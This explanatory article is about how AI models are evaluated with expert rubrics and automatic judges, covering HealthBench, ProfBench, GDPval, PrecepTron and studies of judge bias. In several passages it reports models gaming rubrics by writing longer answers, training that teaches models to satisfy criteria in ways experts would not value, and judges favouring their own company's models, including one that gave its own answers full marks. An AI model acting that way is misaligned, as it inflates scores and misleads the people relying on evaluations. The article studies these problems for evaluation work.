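Research on human tutors offers some evidence about which kind of test question best predicts performance at work. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) followed 86 university students paid by a tutoring programme to teach mathematics online to middle-school pupils. The tutors took six short lessons on skills such as giving praise and reacting to errors. Before and after each lesson, they took a test with two multiple-choice questions and two open-ended ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched transcripts of their real tutoring sessions for moments that called for each skill and scored what the tutor did.

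Across 405 tutor-lesson pairs, tutors who scored one standard deviation higher in training scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in practice. If this is treated as a correlation, ranking two tutors by their training scores would put them in the right order about 58% of the time. For single skills, the correlation was 0.28 for giving praise and −0.02 for reacting to errors, the skill on which tutors had improved most during training.

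Written answers predicted practice better than multiple-choice ones. The researchers compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better and a difference of more than about ten is usually strong evidence for the model with the lower value. The value was 1,150.0 for multiple-choice scores alone, 1,130.0 for written answers alone, and 1,129.7 for the two combined, so the multiple-choice scores added almost nothing to the written answers.

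Gemini marked both the written answers and the real sessions, while the training platform marked the multiple-choice questions. If Gemini gives higher marks to certain phrasing, tutors who use it would do well on both, and written answers would look more predictive than they are. The result would have been more convincing if people had marked even a sample of the sessions.

The true correlation between training and practice may also be higher than 0.25. On three of the six skills, tutors averaged at least 92% before the lesson, which left little room for better tutors to stand out. The marks for practice were probably also noisy. Gemini's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 1 across the skills, though the check covered only ten transcripts. If those marks had a reliability of 0.4, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.40. That would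 still be well below the correlations of around 0.6 that Thomas and colleagues cite for medical simulations.

Another suggested reason for the weak link is that the lessons told tutors when a skill was needed, whereas in a real session they had to notice for themselves. Exam questions for language models also point out the problem, as in "A pupil has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers; what should the teacher do?" A test might predict practice better if it gave the model a page of conversation and left it to find the problem.

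### When higher scores stop impressing doctors

A test that ranks models correctly can still mislead about how much better one is than another. Xu and colleagues collected physicians' rankings of the case analyses, along with scores for each analysis on seven qualities, including the logic of the questions to the patient, the accuracy of the diagnosis and the suitability of the treatment. They then worked out how much weight each quality carried in the rankings. On rankings they had set aside, the weighted scores put 86% of pairs in the same order as the physicians had, so they are a reasonable summary of what the physicians valued.

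The researchers expected this summary score to rise in a straight line with the models' scores on medical benchmarks, but it rose at a diminishing rate. The same benchmark gain raised it less when the model was already strong. Physicians may have been unable to tell very good analyses apart, or the extra benchmark points may have come from abilities that mattered little in these cases. The study included only six models, which is too few to be sure of the curve's shape.

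In tutoring, the pattern was reversed among the top models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored less than one exam point apart, but experts clearly preferred Gemini. A five-point lead on a benchmark therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in expert preference. Buyers can find out how much such a lead matters only by having experts compare models that score close to those on their shortlist.

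## Marking open answers against rubrics written by experts

Experts can write a rubric once, listing what a good answer to each question should contain, and an automatic judge can then check later answers against it without the experts reading them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric partly by its independent criteria, each of which a marker can check separately. This makes it possible to automate the marking, because a model can fairly easily check whether a reply tells a parent when to call an ambulance, while it is hard for a model to judge whether the reply is good medical advice overall.

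### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, the medical benchmark on which physicians disagreed about 22.5% of cases, marks open answers against rubrics written by experts. OpenAI released it in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes one reply.

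TechRound puts the number of criteria at 48,562, or about ten per conversation. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something the reply should contain, and carries a penalty of up to 10 if it describes something the reply should avoid. The score is:

score = points earned / maximum possible points

The maximum counts only the positive criteria. Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old has had diarrhoea since yesterday and asks what to give her. An invented rubric might look like this:

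| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends small, frequent sips of oral rehydration solution | +8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of dehydration that need urgent care | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks whether the child has a fever or blood in her stools | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends loperamide, an anti-diarrhoea drug for adults | −9 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 15/20 = 75% | 6/20 = 30% |

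A reply that recommended only loperamide would score −45%. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, scores for single replies can be negative, but the overall average can't fall below zero.

Reply B still gets 30%, although a parent who followed it could harm the child. Under the formula, enough good advice can offset the points lost for a dangerous mistake. It is therefore better to count the negative criteria separately when assessing harm. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used HealthBench to mark the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one.

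That study also shows that a rubric can be reused without taking more of the experts' time. The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbots, and sixteen months later a team without clinical expertise used 41,180 of those criteria to mark 3,474 search summaries.

### Testing the judge against physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to mark replies in HealthBench. It tested the model by comparing its marks with physicians' marks on the same replies, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples. Measured by macro F1, the model's agreement with physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves.

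F1 measures how well two markers agree on one kind of mark:

F1 = 2 × marks they share / (marks the judge gave + marks the physician gave)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met, as in the HealthBench data. The judge marks 76 as met, and 66 of these match the physician's, so F1 for "met" is 132/153, or 0.86. They also agree on 13 of the criteria marked "not met", out of the physician's 23 and the judge's 24, so F1 for "not met" is 26/47, or 0.55. Macro F1 is therefore 0.71.

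The two agree on 79 of the 100 marks. A judge that marked everything as met would agree on 77, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

The physicians' score of 0.681 is almost exactly what would be expected from their 22.5% disagreement rate. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's score of 0.707 corresponds to disagreeing with a physician about 21% of the time. GPT-4.1 can therefore replace one physician as a marker without much loss, although a single physician is not very reliable.

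Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, so a consistently lenient or harsh judge is a bigger problem. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, as its default judge. On 250 conversations from HealthBench's hard subset, it gave scores of 20.5%, 18.0% and 24.3% to three models that had scored 2%, 8% and 19% in OpenAI's results. The smaller sample and a newer version of one model may explain part of the difference, but the standard errors were only about two points. Testers should compare HealthBench scores only if they come from the same judge.

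### Why long answers collect points

According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI help in OpenAI's original study scored 13%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. This is puzzling because physicians had set the marking criteria, and it would be odd if other physicians knew so little of what the criteria covered.

A more likely explanation is that a doctor typing a reply makes only the few points that matter most. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, and a short reply misses many of them even if everything in it is right. Google's summaries, which averaged 283 words, showed the same pattern, earning 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness.

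A developer can exploit this by making a model write more. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company acknowledges that long answers can raise scores artificially and corrects for length:

adjusted score = raw score − *p* × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters per reply, and *p* is 2.99 points for HealthBench. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 Instant led GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9. GPT-5.1 Instant's replies averaged 2,208 characters, compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and adjusting for length removed the lead, leaving both models at 49.6.

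OpenAI estimated *p* by running several of its own models at different levels of wordiness. Although the penalty is fairer than no adjustment, it may be too high or too low for another company's model, because that model's extra sentences could be more or less useful than those of OpenAI's models.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI followed HealthBench with a harder test for clinicians' own questions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. In some cases, the clinicians deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, scored 59.0%. Here *p* is 1.47 points.

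*InclusionMed* ran 22 models on this test in 2026, eight times per case, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It breaks down the length-adjusted scores of ten leading models by type of task, and the table shows six of them.

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment planning | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
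| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 51.5 | 78.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.9 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 23.3 |

The differences between columns are useful to a buyer. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a reasonable candidate for drafting letters to patients, but its safety score is a good reason to look further before using it for anything else. Some of the low safety scores may have a technical cause, though, because the researchers counted a question as a failure if a provider's filter still blocked it after ten retries.

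OpenAI wrote this test, uses its own model to grade the answers, and used its models to estimate the length penalty. GPT-6 Astra's lead may be deserved, but a buyer should also check results from a test that OpenAI didn't make. On PhysicianBench, a test from other researchers in which models carry out tasks in electronic health records, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61%. Working with records is a different skill from answering questions, so the reversal doesn't prove bias, but it shows that the ranking a hospital sees can depend on whose test it consults.

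### Reports on physics, finance and law

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to mark long reports of the kind a professional might ask a junior colleague to write. One task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets. One criterion is that the memo should mention the risk to the fund's credit rating if the fund breached its liquidity policy.

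The benchmark has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, an expert wrote the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then marked reports by three models. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and the team banned the experts from using language models. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. The experts gave 7,347 verdicts in total, each on whether one report met one criterion.

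Two more experts marked 1,127 of these pairs again, and agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.912. The physicians' kappa on HealthBench was a little under 0.4. Narrower criteria probably explain much of the gap, since experts can easily see whether a memo mentions a credit rating.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges favored their own company's models. For each of the three models that had written reports, they subtracted the experts' average mark from the judge's. They defined the judge's bias as the difference between the highest and lowest of the three results. A judge that is two points too generous to every model has a bias of zero, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting was 0.5 points too harsh on o3, which OpenAI also made, but 5.6 points too harsh on DeepSeek's R1, which gave it a bias of 5.1 points.

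The researchers reduced bias by carefully choosing a judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, instead of retraining one. At high reasoning effort, it favored o3, with a bias of 3.0 points. At low effort, the bias fell to 0.6 points, but the judge made more mistakes on physics, chemistry and style. The team therefore used high effort for those criteria and low effort for the rest, which brought the bias down to 0.5 points. They chose this combination based on its results on the same data, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks. The judge's total scores for the three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 points of those based on experts' marks.

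Marking with this judge cost $0.70, compared with $1,320 for a similar exercise on PaperBench, a test of whether models can reproduce machine-learning research. A full ProfBench run with o3 costs $12 if the tester generates more reports for tasks with widely varying scores than for the rest. PaperBench costs $8,000 to run, and HealthBench costs up to $300. Wang and colleagues claim that ProfBench is two to three orders of magnitude cheaper to run than existing rubric benchmarks. That is true of PaperBench, but HealthBench costs at most about 25 times as much as ProfBench. None of these figures includes the experts' time.

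Length affected scores less on ProfBench than on HealthBench. When the researchers set GPT-5 to write more, its reports grew by about 1,750 characters and gained 1.1 points. On HealthBench, OpenAI's adjustment for length implies that the same extra length would add about 10 points.

For law, the closest equivalent that Chen and colleagues discuss is PRBench, a 2025 benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues that covers legal and financial work. Its rubrics apply to the final answer instead of the reasoning steps, divide quality into separately scored dimensions, and draw on professional standards such as statutes and financial guidelines. Legal criteria probably need more upkeep than medical ones, because a criterion based on a statute becomes wrong when the legislature amends that statute, and it may not be correct in other jurisdictions.

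### What a checklist leaves out

In a rubric test, the model writes its own answer and earns more points for meeting the criteria that experts consider more important. In ProfBench, for example, a critical criterion counts four times as much as an optional one.

But nobody can list everything that makes an answer good or dangerous. Under the invented rubric, a reply that also advised the parent to keep the child home from nursery for two days after the diarrhoea stopped would earn no points for that advice. A reply that recommended aspirin, which can seriously harm young children, would lose no points, because the only penalty is for loperamide.

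Rubric writers can add a broad penalty, such as one for recommending any dangerous medicine. The judge then has to know which medicines are dangerous, so the marking depends more on the judge's medical knowledge and less on the experts'. Specific criteria are easier to mark consistently but miss more errors, so a good rubric probably needs both broad and specific criteria.

The conversation is also fixed up to the last message. Under the invented rubric, a reply earns five points for asking about fever and blood, but the score doesn't measure whether the model would have used the parent's answer sensibly. This matters because current models are weak at asking for information. In *InclusionMed*, the criteria that test this had the lowest median pass rate of eight groups on HealthBench Professional, at 66.1%.

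Errors in the testing software can affect a model's score even when the conversations are fixed. In 115 of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases, the user writes more than once. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the standard testing code passed on only the last message, so a model might receive a request for a table of permitted foods without the earlier messages that showed which diet the user meant. When they passed on the whole conversation, the score of their unchanged system rose from 52.2% to 58.5% with GPT-5 as the judge.

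### Building a system for the rubric

Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, a company that sells software for building AI agents. Their paper shows how a developer can work towards a public rubric without training a model. They built MDIA, a medical system that runs on Google's Gemini models, and tested successive versions on HealthBench Professional. An early version scored 74.3% on kidney medicine but 24.3% on eye medicine. They found that 94% of the positive points it missed were for specialist facts. They then added reference facts for three specialties with many points to gain, and set a target length of 2,000 to 3,000 characters per answer.

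The final version scored 62.7%, 3.7 points more than ChatGPT for Clinicians. MDIA may well have become more useful to eye doctors, since the missing facts were real medicine. But the team chose what to add by looking at the test, so MDIA's score on these 525 cases is probably higher than it would be on new ones. Longer answers may also explain part of the lead. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe no penalty for length, while OpenAI's published scores probably include one. At 3,000 characters, the penalty would be 2.9 points.

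Developers can also use rubrics in training. Chen and colleagues describe a growing body of work in which a judge marks a model's answers against criteria, and the marks serve as the reward. This is a sensible way to teach skills that have no single right answer, but a model can also learn to satisfy the criteria in ways that experts wouldn't value.

The usual protection is to keep some questions secret. Wang and colleagues published half of ProfBench and held back the other half, so a model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably benefited from the public tasks' release. But outsiders can't check the quality of the private criteria. Testing a commercial model also means sending the secret questions to the company that runs it, though the tester can keep the criteria private.

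### How many models pay for a rubric

Writing a rubric takes a lot of expert time before anyone has tested a single model. It becomes cheaper than repeated expert rating when the number of models, *n*, is large enough:

*n* > *F* / (*e* − *a*)

Here *F* is the one-off cost of the rubric, *e* is the cost of having experts rate one model, and *a* is the cost of one automated run. The formula leaves out the set-up costs of the expert ratings. Including them would make the rubric worthwhile slightly sooner.

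Experts spent about 1,200 hours on ProfBench's 80 tasks, or 15 hours per task, not counting the reviewers' time. Running o3 with 16 reports per task cost about $49 including the judge, which equals about half an hour of an expert's time at an assumed $100 an hour. If one expert judged 80 reports from each model and spent an hour on each report, about as long as the comparisons in GDPval took, *e* would be 80 hours for each model. Using the rubrics would then be cheaper overall once at least 16 models were tested. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40, some as judges and some as report writers.

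The answer depends heavily on how long the expert ratings take. The table uses the same 1,200-hour rubric throughout and changes only the kind of rating the rubric would replace.

| Expert rating | Hours per model | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations, as in Google's arena | 760 | 2 |
| 80 long reports, one hour each | 80 | 16 |
| Quick comparisons of answers to doctors' questions | 18 to 41 | 30 to 69 |

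*Estimates assume that an automated run costs the equivalent of half an hour of expert time.*

Rubrics seem most justified in tutoring, but they would also miss the most there, because they can't be used to mark a conversation that hasn't happened yet. A hospital comparing five models on quick questions from doctors would do better to pay physicians to read the answers.

A hospital can avoid the work of writing a rubric by using a public one such as HealthBench, if the questions resemble those its own staff or patients ask. A new rubric has to save as many hours as it took to write before the test stops being useful, which can be soon. *InclusionMed* dropped HealthBench when it was 18 months old because it barely separated current models. If the 1,200-hour rubric lasted as long, a tester who used it in place of the hour-long report ratings would need to test about one new model a month to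 make up the hours spent writing it.

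## Checking an automatic judge against experts, and training it on their ratings

GPT-4.1 marks HealthBench answers about as reliably as a single physician does, but this has been shown only for HealthBench's criteria and the kinds of answer researchers tested. A tester who writes a new rubric or asks a judge to pick the better of two answers has to check the judge again. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this check and warn that "validation on someone else's task does not transfer".

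### Running the check

They suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers from a few cases. Some should be poor, because good answers alone can't show whether the judge recognises a bad one. The sample should also include answers from every model the tester plans to compare.

At least two experts rate each answer separately, without knowing who wrote it or how the automatic judge rated it. Removing the models' names may not be enough to keep the rating blind. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where professionals compared pieces of work, Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

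The judge then marks the same answers. For each criterion, the tester compares how closely the judge agrees with the experts with how closely the experts agree with each other. A judge of tutoring might be good at spotting when a tutor gives the answer away but bad at judging whether a hint suits a ten-year-old, and an average over both criteria would hide the weakness.

This comparison is often unfair because researchers measure the judge against the average of several experts but measure the experts against one another. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to match. If two physicians' ratings correlate at 0.5, a third physician of the same quality would correlate at about 0.58 with their average. A judge that correlated at 0.55 with that average would seem better than a physician but would be slightly worse. To avoid this, the tester can leave out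 one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the others.

Last, the tester looks for bias by comparing the judge's average mark for each model with the experts', as the ProfBench researchers did, and by checking whether the judge rewards length more than the experts do. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found that when an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating were 1.2 times as high from clinicians and from GPT-5, 2.6 times as high from Claude Opus 4.1, and 3.4 times as high from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

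### GDPval and its grader

GDPval tests models on tasks drawn from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. A professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, which takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours, per model.

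OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons at lower cost. Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two verdicts as 1 if they matched, 0.5 if only one was a tie, and 0 if they were opposite. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% among experts.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. Agreement between two experts is therefore about 21 points above chance, while agreement between the grader and an expert is about 16 points above, or three-quarters as much. The averages also include many easy comparisons. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's. The grader did worse on OpenAI's most capable models, so it is less reliable for comparing OpenAI's best model with its rivals.

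The grader can't reliably mark 12 of the 220 tasks. It has no internet access, runs only Python code and handles sounds other than speech poorly. Missing fonts can also make a document look different from what a client would see. OpenAI's published results came from human experts, and the company said it did not consider the grader "a full substitute" for them. How to interpret a GDPval score for a newer model therefore depends on whether experts or an automatic judge produced it.

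### Why good agreement can still give a wrong ranking

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and a clinician decided whether each of 50 answers was appropriate. GPT-5.5 agreed with the clinician on 33 answers, or 66%, the same rate as the GDPval grader. In 16 of the 17 disagreements, GPT-5.5 passed an answer that the clinician failed, so its pass rate was 30 points higher than the clinician's. Grok disagreed with the clinician on 14 answers, but it was more lenient on ten and stricter on four, so its pass rate was only 12 points higher. This clinician was the stricter of two who agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the gap between the judges and the clinician is a matter of opinion.

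A ranking can go wrong when a judge's errors favour some models over others. Suppose experts prefer model A's work to a professional's in 48 of 100 comparisons, and model B's in 44. An automatic judge agrees with the experts on 66 of each model's 100 comparisons. For B, it turns 17 wins into losses and 17 losses into wins, so B still has 44 wins. For A, it turns 24 wins into losses and 10 losses into wins, so A drops to 34. The judge therefore puts B ten points ahead, although the experts put A four points ahead.

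A small check can detect only large biases. With 50 answers, GPT-5.5's leniency of 30 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but Grok's 12 points could be. Measuring the difference in a judge's bias towards two models takes many more answers. If judge and expert disagree on 30% of answers, measuring it to within five points would take about 920 expert-rated answers from each model. A check on 100 answers can therefore show that a judge isn't badly skewed, but not that the judge will rank two similar models correctly.

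To test rankings directly, Feng and colleagues gave three models the pairs of answers that physicians had compared in their study of OpenEvidence. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but much less about the order of the others. Four systems form six pairs, so ranking them on five questions gives 30 pairs to order. The reported correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 22 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 12. Guessing would match the physicians on 15, on average.

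GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every question. Some of the other errors hardly matter, since the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy. Pooling the three judges didn't help, as the pool got 14 pairs right. A hospital could probably have relied on these judges to pick the best of the four systems, but it could not have relied on them to choose among the other three if it had already ruled out OpenEvidence.

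### Three judges and the same medical answers

Buckley and colleagues made a broader comparison. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven studies, for answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They named the dataset GRAND-ROUNDS and tested judges on five of its tasks:

- puzzle cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored on whether a list of possible diagnoses included the right one
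- diagnostic reasoning, scored on a 19-point rubric
- treatment decisions, with a separate rubric for each question
- consultation notes, scored out of ten
- real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, scored like the puzzle cases

The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians'. The last two columns are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and PrecepTron, a judge the researchers made by training Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores.

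| Task | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Emergency cases | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

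*Scores count as close if they are within one point on the 0–5 scale used for puzzle and emergency cases, or within 10% of the maximum mark on the other tasks.*

No untrained model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and the three leading models' marks differed. On diagnostic reasoning, the physicians and Gemini both gave an average mark of 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57% to the same answers, using the same rubric.

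A tester couldn't fix this by adjusting for each model's strictness, because that strictness can change with the type of case. Claude was the harshest of the three on the puzzle cases, averaging 71% to the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases, averaging 82% to their 78%. Newer models have replaced all three and will need to be checked separately.

The very low figures for Claude and GPT-5 on diagnostic reasoning are partly due to how the researchers defined closeness. A judge that took 15 points off every answer would never be within 10%, even if it ranked the answers perfectly. But the two models also did poorly on a version of kappa that penalizes small differences only lightly, scoring 0.48 and 0.54, compared with 0.92 for physicians.

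Unlike Feng and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found that models did not systematically favour their own answers, possibly because Buckley's judges marked single answers against a rubric, which leaves less room for preference than a free choice between two answers. The studies also used different versions of Claude and GPT, so a tester can't assume that a rubric removes the problem.

### Training a judge on a few cases

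The researchers trained PrecepTron with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. They trained a separate set for each rubric, using between 2 and 46 cases per task. Diagnostic reasoning had only two cases, but physicians had scored 93 answers to them, and training on those scored answers raised agreement from 46% to 61%.

Most of the answers had high marks, so a judge could agree with physicians fairly often by giving every answer a high mark. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the low- and middle-scoring examples in the training data, up to five times each, to balance the high ones. When they skipped this step, agreement on the consultation notes stayed about the same but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51, so the agreement rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

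Changing the prompt was not a reliable alternative to training the judge. Adding five scored examples to the untrained model's prompt lowered its agreement with experts on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Using a program to search for better prompt wording lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

Brief training may work because a model already encodes information that its marks don't reflect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes two judges whose marks for the fluency of summaries agreed with experts' marks less than expected by chance. The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to the judges' internal activity, and these reached moderate agreement with the experts on fluency (0.42 to 0.60).

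PrecepTron scored 4 to 15 points higher than Qwen3-32B and matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement rate on three of the five tasks. It fell well short on treatment decisions, where Claude did better without any training. On diagnostic reasoning, it was six points behind the physicians, and the gap in kappa was wider, at 0.80 against 0.92. On the emergency cases, its agreement rate rose but its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

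These comparisons also slightly favor the judges, because the researchers compared judges with the physicians' agreed or average score but compared physicians with one another. On the two tasks where PrecepTron fell short, only three or four cases remained for testing, so we can't predict with much confidence how it would do on a different set of cases.

PrecepTron's main practical advantage is that a hospital can run it on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, so patients' records never have to leave the building. A tester who can send records elsewhere should try several leading models first, since one may be good enough, as Gemini was on diagnostic reasoning.

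### Repeating five studies without new grading

Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to re-mark the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases they had trained it on. Its marks reproduced all the main findings. For example, GPT-4 still did at least as well on both diagnosis and treatment as physicians who had only conventional resources. In the emergency department study, accuracy still rose between a patient's arrival and admission, as doctors and models received more information.

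This is good evidence that PrecepTron can stand in for the original physicians, but much weaker evidence that the studies were right, because PrecepTron learned from scores given in them. If a panel was too generous to GPT-4, a judge trained on its scores would probably be too generous as well. The researchers acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits each panel's preferences and that re-marking old answers doesn't repeat the randomised trials in which physicians used GPT-4.

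A judge like this is most useful for comparing models over time, because it can score next year's models by the original panel's standard. A hospital could also train a second judge on ratings from its own specialists and see whether the conclusions change.

### Credit after forty words

Automatic marking also let the researchers run an experiment that would have taken a panel far too long. They showed GPT-5 the beginning of each case, then a little more at each step, and had PrecepTron mark every answer. The puzzle cases were 50 that the journal had published since the start of 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended. A typical case is about 1,600 tokens long.

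With 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), GPT-5 earned full credit on 42% of the puzzle cases under a lenient rule, common in published studies, that accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten. The figure fell to 14% when the list could have only three entries and to 12% when only the first diagnosis counted.

In one case, GPT-5 had seen only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this" when it put the correct diagnosis, a rare inflammation of the brain, first on its list. Those words don't point to any illness, but a model can make a good guess if it has learned which diseases tend to appear in journal puzzles about young women.

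The rubric for diagnostic reasoning was also easy to satisfy. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks within 50 tokens on all four test cases, although in three of them none of the three diagnoses it listed was right. The rubric gives points for weighing evidence for and against each candidate, so a well-argued wrong answer can score well. In the treatment tasks, the question often contained the important details.

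PrecepTron may have given some of the credit in error. It gave full marks to a list that attributed a woman's racing heart to an overactive thyroid or a common rhythm disorder. She actually had an abnormal passage between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a complication of earlier treatment for the rhythm disorder. Buckley and colleagues suggest that PrecepTron may have learned this leniency from the physicians.

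Checking a judge against experts can't reveal this kind of fault, because the judge and the experts share it. A tester can look for it by having models answer from the first 40 words of each case. If those answers score almost as well as answers from the whole case, the tester learns little about how a model uses the rest of the evidence, even with a better judge.

### Why narrow tasks give better agreement

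Published results on automatic judges seem to contradict one another. In *MedBench v4*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) report kappas above 0.82 between a judge and physicians on key tasks in a very large Chinese medical benchmark. About 1,000 medical professionals rated a random fifth of the items. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda and found an average kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician.

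The MedBench judge, a Qwen model, was given a description of what each score meant and a reference answer for each answer it marked, so it could do much of the job by comparing two texts. The judges in the Rwandan study had to score answers from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria, such as whether an answer showed an understanding of the local context, without Rwandan guidelines or worked examples. The clinicians' kappa with one another was only 0.32, so no judge could have come close to MedBench's figure.

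HealthBench comes between the two, because its judge has no reference answer but only has to check criteria written for each case. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench might replace a general criterion, such as agreement with medical consensus, with a check that the answer names a particular drug and dose. The physicians who wrote the rubric have already made the hard judgement about what matters.

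A coarser scale also raises agreement, partly because raters are more likely to agree by chance. In *POET* (2026), a judge and clinicians rated how similar pairs of eligibility rules for clinical trials were, on a scale from 0 to 3. The judge gave the same score as the clinicians 77% of the time, and agreement rose to 88% when the researchers merged the scores into two groups. If raters used all the scores equally often, merging them would raise chance agreement from 25% to 50%, and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.70 before merging and 0.77 after. The merged scale also can't separate a good answer from an excellent one. The 77% and 88% figures leave out the 55 of 200 ratings on which the clinicians had disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

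*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single judge's agreement with experts can vary between criteria. Six physicians scored AI-written second opinions on difficult cases from 0 to 3 on eight main criteria. The researchers then searched for the best instructions to give the judge on each criterion. On 30 cases set aside for testing, this lowered the judge's average error from 0.86 to 0.78 points. The error on factual accuracy fell from 1.22 to 0.63, but the error on clinical safety rose from 1.00 to 1.07. Some of the new instructions also drifted from what the criterion meant.

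The judge's average error in scoring the quality of the final conclusion was 1.67 points, with or without the new instructions. Giving every answer a score of 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5 points, so the judge did worse on this criterion than a fixed score would have. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the error measure may include penalties for answers that the judge declined to score. But accuracy on this criterion matters because the conclusion is the part of a second opinion that a patient's doctor is most likely to act on.

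The judge in this study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the eight models under test. Its scores placed it second for final reports, 0.03 to 0.04 points ahead of the next model. It also gave its own treatment plans in the free-form reports full marks every time it scored them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first overall, averaged 2.77 out of 3 on the same criterion. The judge's second place is not believable given its narrow lead and self-scoring, but GPT-5.6 Sol's first place is fairly believable because its lead was larger and a different model scored its work.

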